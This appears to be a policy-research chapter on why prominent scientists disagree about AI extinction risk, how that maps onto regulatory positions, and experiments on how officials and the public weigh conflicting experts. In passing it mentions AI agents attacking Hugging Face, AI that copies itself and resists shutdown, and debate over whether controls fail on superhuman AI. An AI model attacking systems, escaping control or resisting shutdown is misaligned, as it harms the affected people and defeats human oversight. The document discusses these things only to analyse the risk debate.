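The podcaster Lex Fridman has interviewed many of the best-known people on both sides. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract his guests' reasoning from episodes released between 2018 and March 2026. They broke each argument into premises and paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the 9,182 pairs. They then looked for the root disagreements, those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

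| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (what leads to what) | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Fact about the present or past | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Facts were the most common kind of premise, but guests disagreed about them much less often than this would suggest. Two-thirds of the root disagreements were about causes or forecasts.

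One of the pairs is LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes nobody can control a superintelligence permanently. Both treat human extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI's abilities will grow slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether a world with many well-behaved AI systems could recover from a disastrous failure. LeCun argues that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies, and Yampolskiy replies that extinction would leave no second chance to do so.

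These premises are specific, as they should be in a scientific dispute. But Koçak and colleagues analysed what people said and made no claims about their motives, and a well-paid advocate could also offer a precise causal argument. The guests all appeared on one podcast, which favours scientific and technical subjects, so they may have talked less about values than they would have elsewhere. The method can detect disputes over values, though. Values caused a larger share of the disagreement in arguments about AI companions.

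Another possible weakness is that the analysis used language models from companies with an interest in the debate. Models from DeepSeek and Anthropic extracted the premises, and one from OpenAI made the final decisions. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196. This suggests the extraction was reliable, but the check did not cover which disagreements the models classified as roots.

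### Whether sceptics have heard the arguments

Another explanation is that many sceptics do not know the case they are rejecting. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, mostly academics, about their beliefs and their knowledge of safety research. Instrumental convergence is the idea behind Hinton's argument about subgoals, but 63% of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name.

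People who knew the concepts were less sceptical. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves, agreed that "we can always just turn off" a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises.

The evidence that unfamiliarity with safety ideas explains the disagreement is thin. In the survey, the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The cause could also run the other way, if people who are already worried read about safety. Only about 10% of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship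 programme that also funded the survey.

Field also gave participants a randomly chosen short text, such as a passage by Stuart Russell on alignment or a news article that did not mention extinction. None of the texts clearly changed their views. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration read far more, could explain the opposing arguments, and still put the risk at 0.12%. Unfamiliarity may explain why some researchers dismiss the danger quickly, but it does not explain the view of LeCun, who has argued with Hinton and Bengio about it for years.

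### Money, jobs and reputation

LeCun, Ng and Li have business ties, but nearly everyone else prominent in the dispute also has some interest in it. Governments fund Bengio's non-profit because they consider unsafe AI a problem. Safety researchers depend on grants for safety research, and employees who warn about AI often hold shares in the companies they warn about. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, also paid for the adversarial collaboration that studied the disagreement, and its staff recommended some of the participants who were concerned about AI risk.

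Reputation may matter as much as money, and scientists don't have to declare it as an interest. Hinton and LeCun have both defended their positions in public for years, and either would be embarrassed to be wrong.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, asserts that vested interests, mostly financial, heavily shape the debate and lead to motivated reasoning and groupthink. He also attributes the disagreement to differences in expertise, psychology and politics, and he does not measure the effect of vested interests.

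If the warnings were marketing, as critics charge, they should come mainly from people who sell AI. Some company executives fit that description, but Hinton, who left Google before he spoke out, and academics such as Russell do not. A company can also advertise its model's power more safely by announcing that the model has proved a theorem, which does not invite regulation.

The opposite charge is that people dismiss the danger to protect their products. If so, people with no products to protect should be much less sceptical. Michael I. Jordan, who works for a public research institute, is a clear exception, and so are the academics at Bengio's old institute who argued against extinction risk. Field's survey allows a rough comparison between occupations, because respondents rated the statement that people overstate catastrophic risks from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Industry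 staff averaged 3.57 and academics 3.27. This fits the charge, but the difference is small and few respondents worked in industry. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, which might be because of their jobs, what they have learned, or the worries that led them into the field.

Jensen Huang's claim that the risk is zero comes closer to manufactured doubt than anything LeCun or Ng has argued. Huang may believe it, but he sells AI chips and is not an AI scientist, and nobody could establish that the risk is exactly zero.

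Officials should give less weight to a statement from someone with a stake in the question, but they should not treat it as evidence for the opposite view. In the earlier example using Bayes' rule, reassurance from a trusted scientist lowered an official's estimate of the danger from 31% to 10%. A scientist with shares in an AI company might offer reassurance 90% of the time if AI were safe and 60% of the time if it were dangerous. That reassurance would lower the estimate only to 23%. Officials should similarly discount a warning from somebody whose grants depend on AI being seen as dangerous. People who speak against their own interests, such as a safety researcher who lowers their estimate of the risk, deserve more weight.

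### How news coverage widens the split

Coverage can exaggerate a disagreement even if everyone involved is honest. One form is what journalists call false balance, where a report gives opposing claims equal weight without considering the evidence or the speakers' expertise and interests. About 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, so a programme that invites one scientist from each side gives the other 3% half the airtime.

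AI is a different case because both sides have substantial support, so a debate between Hinton and Ng doesn't promote a fringe view. It does leave out the middle, where most researchers' estimates fall. A producer needs no hidden motive to choose this format, since two famous friends who disagree about human extinction make a more engaging programme than someone who puts the chance at around 10%.

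The podcast study shows that audiences hear few neutral views on existential risk. Of the 209 conclusions on the subject that Koçak and colleagues identified, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. In the discussions of AI and human relationships, about a third of the conclusions were neutral. The podcast figures are only roughly comparable with the survey's, because a guest who put the risk at 10% could count as a pessimist.

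An obvious remedy is to tell the audience about each speaker's expertise and interests. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2025) reports three experiments on how people use that information. The participants were 105 Australian students, 110 people recruited online from many countries, and 105 Australians recruited online. Each read 16 short news items in which one scientist made a claim and another called it debatable. The researchers varied whether the dissenter worked in the relevant field and whether the dissenter had a vested interest, such as a job with a company that the finding could hurt.

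In all three groups, average belief in the original claim was lower when the dissenter was a relevant expert than when the dissenter came from another field. On a scale from 0 to 10, the averages were 5.54 and 6.19 for the students, 5.94 and 6.24 for the online group, and 6.37 and 6.83 for the Australian group.

A dissenter's vested interest had less effect. Students believed the claim slightly more when the dissenter had one (an average of 6.06 against 5.67), but it made no significant difference overall in the other two groups. In the third experiment, participants trusted a dissenter with a vested interest about one point less, but were no more inclined to believe the scientist the dissenter had contradicted.

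If people react the same way to AI, telling them that LeCun runs a company would make them trust him less without undoing much of the doubt he raises about Hinton's claim. They may not, because van Antwerpen and colleagues deliberately chose neutral topics, such as how high a bird flies on moonlit nights. Their dissenters also gave no reasons, whereas LeCun gives many. Every news item included a dissenter, so the experiments cannot show how much belief would have risen if nobody had objected.

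### Which explanation fits, and what could settle the rest

The disagreement between scientists such as Hinton and LeCun is mainly scientific. People without an obvious stake also disagree, and much of the dispute concerns specific claims about how fast AI will improve and whether people can recover from its failures. Interests better explain the loudest claims by executives, and news coverage helps explain why the field looks more polarised than its members are. Nobody has measured how much money or reputation makes an individual scientist more confident than the evidence justifies.

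Forecasting records do not yet show whom to trust. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examined 38 questions from its 2022 tournament that now have answers. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. But across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters' accuracy was unrelated to how high they thought existential risk was.

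More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, as will the question about METR. Based on the participants' own forecasts, the METR answer will probably leave most of the gap open. Researchers could learn something sooner by asking the same 22 people again. The sceptics said in 2023 that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory. The Hugging Face attack was a limited demonstration, since a break-in is less serious than an AI that copies itself and resists being shut down. If the attack did not change the sceptics' views at all, that would suggest that they need much stronger evidence than they expected.

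Showing whether interests amplify the dispute requires different evidence. Surveys could record researchers' shares, grants and employers alongside their risk estimates, and track those who change jobs. If people became less worried after joining an AI company and more worried after leaving one, money or loyalty would be a likely cause, although new information could have the same effect. The strongest evidence against the tobacco companies came from their own files, which showed that they knew more than they admitted. An AI company would be manufacturing doubt in the same way if it reassured the public while its own staff recorded a serious danger. If a company warned of extinction while its internal assessments put the risk near zero, Ng would be right that the warning was hype.

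## Whether scientists who disagree about the danger also disagree about policy

A legislator cannot infer which laws a scientist would support just from how dangerous that scientist thinks AI is. The scientist's position also depends on how much a rule would reduce the danger and what other drawbacks it would have. Suppose two advisers both put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. One would vote for a slowdown in their own country because they think it would cut the chance to 5%. The other would vote against it because they expect a less careful rival abroad to take the lead, which would raise the chance to 12%.

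### Four combinations of risk and remedy

The table sorts some prominent people by both questions. Its columns compare each person only with others in the same row.

| | Wants stricter limits | Wants looser limits |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the risk of extinction seriously | Hinton, Bengio and Russell: no superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic: continued development at a slower pace, with mandatory safety tests |
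| Doubts that AI will soon threaten humanity | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor: required disclosure, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers | LeCun and Ng: no slowdown (LeCun) and no licences (Ng), though LeCun wants safety standards |

Amodei and Narayanan disagree sharply about how dangerous AI is, but both want outsiders to examine the most capable models. Bristow and colleagues describe a similar combination of disagreement about danger and agreement about policy in two larger groups. Researchers who study present harms such as discrimination generally think AI has a negligible chance of escaping control in the foreseeable future, while alignment researchers expect that uncontrollable systems will eventually be possible. Both groups still support many of the same policy proposals.

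Sometimes the two disagreements do coincide. Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported California's SB 1047, and LeCun, Ng and Li opposed it.

### What two opposing teams agreed on

In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor, the computer scientists who object to basing policy on extinction forecasts, published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and rejected treating it like a separate, potentially superintelligent species. That same month, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and progress accelerates sharply.

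In September, Narayanan and Kapoor explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) why it was hard to find a "middle ground" between the two views. Two months later, both teams signed a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). It grew out of a workshop where people from both sides spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

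They still disagreed about the longer term. The *AI 2027* team's median dates for "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, ranged from 2030 to 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Even so, they agreed on these measures:

| Measure | What the joint statement asks for |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Frontier developers must be open about their safety measures and should explain why they believe their systems are safe |
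| Outside testing | Independent auditors evaluate systems during training and at the end of it |
| Incident reporting | News of safety incidents reaches the public quickly |
| Whistleblowers | Stronger protection |
| Independent research | Safe harbours for outside safety researchers |
| Government expertise | Technical staff who can follow the industry and help evaluate models |
| Critical systems | No autonomous control by current AI over, for example, nuclear weapons or data centres |

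These measures make sense on either forecast, because both teams thought rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and considered alignment unsolved. But their joint statement is a list of aims, far from a draft law. In it, they say developers should be "required" to disclose their safety measures, but not whether a law should compel audits, who would pay for them or what should happen to a model that fails. The two teams might well disagree about that last question.

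Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Kokotajlo's team about how far controls on AI can be trusted. Narayanan and Kapoor think controls other than alignment can provide much of the protection against AI risks, while the team expects those controls to fail once AI is far more capable than people. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the team also objects to treating some risks as "speculative" and giving them lower priority.

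One of the two teams' shared forecasts was that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently at the start of 2029. That forecast failed when the Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026. In July 2026, Narayanan had said that his framework would hold unless something like recursive self-improvement broke the pattern (Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*).

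He and Kapoor now test for that directly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reported that expert reviewers had firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. The three also criticised people who treat slowing AI's capabilities as the main way to keep society safe, and said the focus should be on making society more resilient. Kokotajlo, by contrast, became more hopeful that summer because employees of the leading companies had asked for the means to slow down. So the two sides agree on disclosure but still disagree about how fast AI should advance.

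### People who share the alarm and want different laws

In 2023, the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Amodei) and Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) joined Hinton, Bengio and Russell in signing the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which did not propose a remedy.

In a statement published on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that the work would be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

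Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed this statement too. The Future of Life Institute named Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang as examples of company executives who had signed. It did not name Altman, Amodei or Hassabis, although some of their companies' researchers had signed. The statement later passed 134,000 signatures, but anyone could sign, so the total is weak evidence of what scientists think.

This proposal would keep the prohibition in force while scientists disagree. Sceptics who say that costly rules need a consensus draw the opposite conclusion, treating disagreement as a reason not to have the rule. The statement does not define a "broad" consensus, so a government would have to decide how many dissenters it could overrule.

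Even the signatories describe the proposal differently. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In practice, it resembles a licensing requirement that nobody can yet meet. How strict the requirement is depends on whether anyone can say what proof of safety would be enough.

Many people inside the companies want something milder. A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research, but it didn't ask anyone to slow down yet (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, July 2026). Amodei signed it, and OpenAI endorsed it.

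The open letter's signatories disagreed about what should happen next, according to comments collected by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity must coordinate a slowdown to survive. One colleague was "not in favor of stopping", and another, Dean Ball, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Nate Soares considered the letter too soft. He said that experts put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at either 2–20% or above 90%, and that a bridge with such odds of collapsing would be closed immediately.

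In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei went further than the letter. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to this at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments. Training would continue throughout this process.

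He had signed the extinction statement three years earlier, but thought a pause made little sense at the time because researchers could not learn much about controlling powerful models from the weak ones then available. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face attack. Altman, who had also publicly accepted the risk long before, changed his position too. After the attack he said that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

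Others agree that the race is dangerous but would not let the companies decide how fast it goes. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but questioned whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race.

The remedies differ mainly in who decides and when. Under a prohibition, nobody may build the system until the conditions are met. Under licensing, which Bengio has recommended, a regulator judges each developer or model in advance. Liability leaves the decision to the company and makes it pay for harm afterwards. A company that slows down alone bears most of the burden while its rivals carry on, so Amodei's plan eventually depends on governments.

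### The quarrel over open weights

On 22 November 2026, LeCun reposted a clip of Amodei testifying to the US Senate in July 2023, according to 凤凰网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026). In it, Amodei warned that once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer monitor how people use the model or cut off their access. LeCun replied that Amodei had been exaggerating the dangers since GPT-2 "so that open models would be made illegal" and Amodei would stay in control. He called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism" (Faisal, 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*).

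GPT-2 is a fair example of an exaggerated fear. OpenAI, where Amodei was vice president of research, announced the model in 2019 but held back the full version as too dangerous. Cornell researchers later scored the credibility of text from different versions, and the full model got 6.91 out of 10, while a smaller version that was already public got 6.72. But the GPT-2 case is weak evidence about today's models.

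LeCun's claim about what Amodei wants is harder to support. In July, Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and wrote that tests should determine whether open models are riskier. He also wanted tighter chip controls on China and action against companies that train models by copying the outputs of others.

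Such tests could still amount to a ban on open-weights models, depending on what a model has to do to pass. If a developer had to show that it could cut off a user who misused the model, no open-weights model would pass. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes such models good. Axios (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that closed-model companies stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open models.

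LeCun's statements suggest that his view of the policy shapes his argument about the risk. In June, he objected to a US rule that kept foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and compared it to banning the printing press (Kitson 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans*). In November, he made the same comparison about open weights. Both cases involve limits on who may use AI, but they have little else in common.

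His explanation of Amodei's warnings also changed. In October he told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded" and that talk of AI killing everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". By November, he was describing the warnings as a bid for control. Both explanations could be true, but only the first implies that Amodei believes his own warnings.

Neither explanation addresses Amodei's warning about published weights. LeCun's better argument is that open models let people everywhere build assistants that suit their own languages and values. Legislators would have to weigh that benefit against the risk of misuse even if nobody expected AI to cause extinction.

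### What researchers want from governments

Few surveys have asked AI researchers about regulation, and the most detailed figures concern AI systems that can feel and perceive. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 researchers who had published at major AI conferences and 825 American adults.

The researchers were almost evenly divided on whether governments should regulate such systems immediately, with 41% in favour and 40% against. But 66% rejected an outright ban, and 78% rejected the idea that governments should never regulate them. Support for immediate regulation was higher among the public, at 66%.

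These answers suggest that many researchers want something between a ban and no rules. The answers may not apply to ordinary AI, since someone who doubts that machines will ever feel anything could oppose a rule for that reason. Each person saw only half of the 14 policy statements, so about 290 researchers answered each one.

In the November 2026 survey, more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That result is consistent with these answers, because researchers who reject a ban can still want a slowdown, as Amodei does.

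### Which disagreement matters more to a legislator

Whether scientists who disagree about the danger also disagree about policy depends on the bill. Narayanan and Kokotajlo could both support a duty to report incidents, so a committee considering one does not need to settle the chance of extinction first. It would need to do so before deciding whether to prohibit superintelligence.

At a hearing, legislators could ask each witness whether they would change their position on a specific clause if they accepted their opponents' estimate of the risk. Ng's objection that licences protect large companies would apply even if the danger were real, so evidence about compliance costs might influence him more than another argument about extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor have said that their view will have failed if strong AGI arrives within the decade, so evidence about how fast AI is improving itself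 should matter most to them.

Legislators should also ask how a clause would change the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster, because the danger depends on how people build and govern it.

A survey could measure how closely views on policy track views on the danger by asking the same researchers for a probability of extinction and whether they support several specific measures. Suppose 80% of those who put the risk below 1% and 85% of those who put it above 20% supported incident reporting. A legislature could then pass that rule without waiting for scientists to agree about the danger. If support for licensing were 25% in the first group and 75% in the second, better evidence about the danger might change many researchers' minds about licensing. If support were about 50% in both groups, legislators would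 learn more from hearings on what licences cost and whether anyone could enforce them.

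## What experiments show about conflicting experts

A legislator who hears two eminent witnesses contradict each other may understand both arguments and still not know whom to believe. Economists and psychologists have studied what people do in that position, mostly using bets or short news stories about subjects such as climate change and vaccines. Few of these experiments involved officials. The results suggest that conflicting advice can make people more or less cautious, depending on what the experts say.

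### Two experts and an urn

In *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, Berger and Bosetti describe an experiment they ran at the UN climate conference in Paris in December 2015. They interviewed 80 participants from 49 countries, including 43 negotiators, and most of the others came from campaign groups or research. Each participant bet on red or black and could win €50 if a ball drawn from an urn had that colour. Only one participant in 50, chosen at random, would play for real money.

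The first urn held 50 red and 50 black balls. Participants compared it with three others and could say they had no preference. Their only information about one of the three came from two experts, whom the researchers described as experienced and as having excellent track records.

| The other urn | Preferred the 50–50 urn | No preference | Preferred the other urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coin flip decides whether all the balls are red or all are black | 24 | 41 | 15 |
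| One expert says all the balls are red, the other says all are black | 41 | 23 | 16 |
| 100 balls in an unknown mix | 46 | 22 | 12 |

Most participants (46 of 80) avoided the unknown mix. They showed ambiguity aversion, meaning they preferred a gamble with known odds to a similar one with unknown odds. Avoiding the unknown mix did not improve their chances, because they could have picked a colour by tossing a coin and had an even chance of winning whatever the urn contained.

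The coin-flip urn helps explain why people avoided the experts' urn. Either urn could be all red or all black, but participants knew the odds of the coin flip and did not know how likely each expert was to be right. Since 41 participants avoided the experts' urn and only 24 avoided the coin-flip urn, not knowing whom to believe probably bothered them more than the extra step in the calculation. The evidence is weaker for the negotiators, some of whom may have reacted to the extra step itself. Only 15 of the 43 negotiators had no preference between the coin-flip urn and the 50–50 urn, compared with 26 of the other 37 participants.

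An official who listens to Hinton and LeCun is like someone facing the experts' urn, because nobody can give the odds that either scientist is right. The official also has to decide before anyone knows who is right.

People seem to have reacted to the experts' urn and the urn with the unknown mix in much the same way. Of the 41 participants who avoided the experts' urn, 34 also avoided the unknown mix. This fits the worry that officials confuse experts who disagree with experts who are all unsure. The experiment does not show that conflict between experts is worse than shared ignorance, because participants never compared the two urns and slightly fewer avoided the experts' urn than the unknown mix.

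Ambiguity aversion also doesn't predict which AI policy an official will prefer. Berger and Bosetti argue that it supports larger cuts in emissions, because the unknown odds come from warming. An official who thinks of AI this way would give something up to slow it down. But a new licensing law also has unknown effects, and an official who worries more about those might leave things as they are.

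### The expert who sounds certain

Extinction is a loss, and people often treat unknown odds differently when they stand to lose something. In *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012) asked 61 engineering students in Paris to imagine that they might lose €1,000. Two experts gave the chance of this loss. The researchers then used a series of choices to find the certain loss that each student considered just as bad as the gamble.

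| What the experts said | Average certain loss considered equally bad |
|---|---|
| Both said 10% | €146 |
| Both said it was between 0% and 20% | €221 |
| One said 0% and the other said 20% | €102 |

The midpoint of the experts' estimates was 10% in every case, yet students would have paid more than twice as much to avoid the shared uncertainty as to avoid the conflict. They behaved as though the chance of loss were about 19% when both experts were unsure and about 6% when the experts disagreed. Baillon and colleagues' explanation is that people give extra weight to an expert who sounds certain, and an expert who says 0% sounds more certain than one who says 20%.

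A second experiment, with 61 students in Rotterdam, supported this only in part. Shared uncertainty near 10% again seemed worse to students than conflict, but this time they didn't treat the conflict as less than a 10% risk. When the researchers asked directly for best estimates, the extra weight was clear only at high probabilities, and it was tiny. If one expert said 80% and the other 100%, the average answer was 91%, one point above the midpoint. None of the students stood to lose real money in either experiment.

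If officials respond as the Paris students did, a flat denial will influence them more than a careful warning. Jensen Huang's "0% chance" is a flat denial and LeCun's "zero concerns" is close to one, whereas Hinton and Bengio admit that they could be wrong. Officials might then spend less on protection than if all the scientists had said they were unsure. A scientist who declared that extinction was certain would also be more influential, so the effect does not always favour the sceptics.

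These results are compatible with those from the Paris urns. In Rotterdam, when the experts said 40% and 60%, students behaved as though the chance of losing were 54%, showing a slight dislike of conflict similar to that found at the climate conference. People may dislike expert conflict when the odds are roughly even and mind it less when one expert rules the danger out. However, the estimates in these student experiments were never more than 20 percentage points apart, and Hinton's and LeCun's are much further apart.

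### Officials who keep their own estimates

Officials usually already have an opinion when they consult an expert. In *COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues asked 217 policymakers at the same Paris conference how likely they thought it was that warming by 2100 would fall in each of four ranges, from under 2°C to over 4°C. The policymakers then saw a chart of what the major climate models predicted for a particular emissions path, and gave their probabilities again, assuming the world followed that path.

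About 19% of the policymakers adopted the models' forecasts almost exactly, 61% moved towards the forecasts, and 18% did not change any of their answers. As a group, they gave the models less weight than their own earlier beliefs. Someone who followed that pattern, starting at 10% and seeing a forecast of 50%, would have ended up below 30%.

A group of 140 European business students began with similar estimates and moved closer to the forecasts. The policymakers were more confident in their first answers, which may explain part of the difference. Negotiators may also have been reluctant to depart from their country's official position, or may have doubted that the world would follow the emissions path in the question. Similarly, an official defending a government's position on AI may not respond to better evidence, however clearly a scientist presents it.

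Bosetti and colleagues also varied the chart. One version showed only the average forecast and the range that covered 90% of the models. Another added the models that fell outside the range, and the third showed every model's forecast as a separate dot. Policymakers who saw every model gave answers closer to the science, although policymakers rated all three charts equally credible. The chart made no significant difference to the students, so tests on students may not show which format works best for policymakers.

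Officials made more use of the science when they could see how much the models differed, which is encouraging. For AI, the equivalent would be a chart of every estimate from a survey of researchers, instead of a single median or a debate between two famous scientists. But the third chart did not help with the most extreme range, warming of more than 4°C, which is the closest of the four to a catastrophe. Many officials may also find any probabilities hard to use. Only 18% of the policymakers gave probabilities that added up to 100%, although the four ranges covered every possibility.

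Officials respond to experts who agree with each other. In *Do Policymakers Listen To Experts?*, Lee (2021) surveyed 690 US state and local officials about needle exchanges for drug users, a ban on genetically modified food and rent control. All read a short background note, which mentioned that some people objected to the policy or the product. For each issue, about half of the officials, chosen at random, also read one sentence reporting what experts at several universities had concluded. The experts had found that needle exchanges do not increase drug use, that genetically modified food is safe to eat and that rent control does not increase the overall supply of affordable housing.

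The sentence moved officials' policy preferences towards the experts' findings by 0.08 on modified food and 0.09 on rent control, on a scale from 0 to 1. These shifts equal about half a step on a seven-step scale from strong support to strong opposition. The effect on needle exchanges was 0.04, too small to distinguish from chance. On needle exchanges and rent control, officials' beliefs about what experts think changed somewhat more than their own preferences did. On modified food, both changed by the same amount.

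Lee concluded that officials moved towards the evidence whichever party it suited. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues later reran the analysis on the same data and got nearly identical results, reported in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*. Party may still have had some influence. When Lee counted only whether officials ended up agreeing with the experts on rent control, the sentence raised the share who did by about 5 percentage points among Democrats and 21 among Republicans, who were already more sceptical of the policy.

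Narayanan's and Kokotajlo's teams disagree about the danger of AI, but both support incident reporting and outside tests. An adviser could therefore honestly report expert agreement on some of the remedies, though not on the chance that AI causes extinction. Lee's results suggest that telling officials about this agreement would help those measures a little.

### What disagreement does to the public

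There is much more evidence on the public. *A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) covers 48 publications that reported 68 experiments with 38,947 people in total. In each experiment, some participants read a scientific message that included uncertainty and others read one that did not. The researchers compared how much the two groups believed the message, trusted its source or intended to follow its advice.

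The reviewers made sense of seemingly contradictory results by separating four kinds of uncertainty. A message might mention a gap in knowledge, give a range or probability, add that all scientific findings can change, or report that experts or studies disagree. Harmful effects appeared in 17 of the 48 publications, mostly when messages reported disagreement. Ranges and probabilities mostly raised trust and belief or made no difference.

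According to Gustafson and Rice, disagreement never had a positive effect. Their summary table seems to include one exception, a 2006 experiment on electromagnetic fields in which reporting disagreement improved people's opinion of the state of scientific knowledge, but the general pattern is still clear. They suggest that a dissenting expert does more damage than a range because the dissenter gives people direct evidence against the claim.

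In this review, a harmful effect means that people believed a message less, whatever the message was. If a news story warns that AI is dangerous, a dissenting scientist should make readers less worried, and if it reports that AI is safe, a dissenter should make them more worried. The review suggests that disagreement weakens whichever claim people hear first, and much AI coverage presents both claims together. It therefore does not show that public disagreement helps opponents of regulation.

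Prior beliefs can also reverse the effect. In one of the vaccine experiments, reading that scientists disagreed about safety made supporters of vaccines more supportive and opponents more opposed. The subject matters too. In an earlier experiment by Gustafson and Rice, disagreement did some harm to a message about climate change but none to messages about food labelling or dangerous machinery.

In two of the climate experiments, warning people beforehand about attempts to mislead them cancelled the damage. Such a warning is fair when a few interested parties have exaggerated the dispute, but it would be misleading for AI, because a large share of the field really does think the risk is small.

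The review's results are hard to apply to a long public argument because it includes only experiments in which the uncertainty appeared within a single message. It doesn't cover people who hear from one scientist in May and another in September. Many of the samples were also small, and journals may have turned down experiments that found no effect.

People also differ in how they explain a dispute between experts. In *Public perceptions of expert disagreement*, Dieckmann, Johnson and colleagues (2015) asked 342 Americans about expert forecasts on subjects such as health, terrorism and the economy. People with less education, or who knew little about the subject, tended to blame the experts' incompetence. People who thought they knew more about the subject tended to suspect bias from money or ideology. The most educated people, and those who did best on reasoning tests, were the most likely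 to say that experts disagree because the world is complicated and unpredictable.

None of the forecasts was about AI, but the second result may describe many legislators and their staff. Someone who follows AI closely knows that LeCun runs a company and Amodei a larger one, and could easily decide the whole dispute is about money. The third explanation is more likely to lead an official to ask for better evidence. The study measured which opinions go together, so it cannot show that learning more about a subject makes people suspicious.

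### Experiments and polls about AI

A few studies have tested messages about AI itself. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which people read that scientists agree. The messages made people think there was more agreement, which was linked to more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope. Those changes in turn increased people's support for AI research and their willingness to raise awareness of it.

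The experiments did not test support for regulation. A person who becomes more hopeful about AI may want more money for research but fewer rules. The gains in support were also indirect. The researchers could randomly assign who read the message but not who became hopeful, so it is less certain that hope increased support than that the message increased hope.

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested which warnings about AI would move people to sign a petition or contact a representative. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes, four at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling each time. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, though they did somewhat better among people under 25. On jobs and children, a plain description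 of the risk was more compelling than an appeal to consensus.

This method ranks messages against each other, so it cannot show that a warning about extinction fails to persuade. Even the lowest-ranked of six messages can increase support for a law. The test also came before the agents' attack on Hugging Face, which gave people a concrete event to connect with losing control of AI. Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and communications organisations that want the public to demand action on AI. They therefore had a practical reason to find out which message works, but no obvious reason to favour jobs over extinction.

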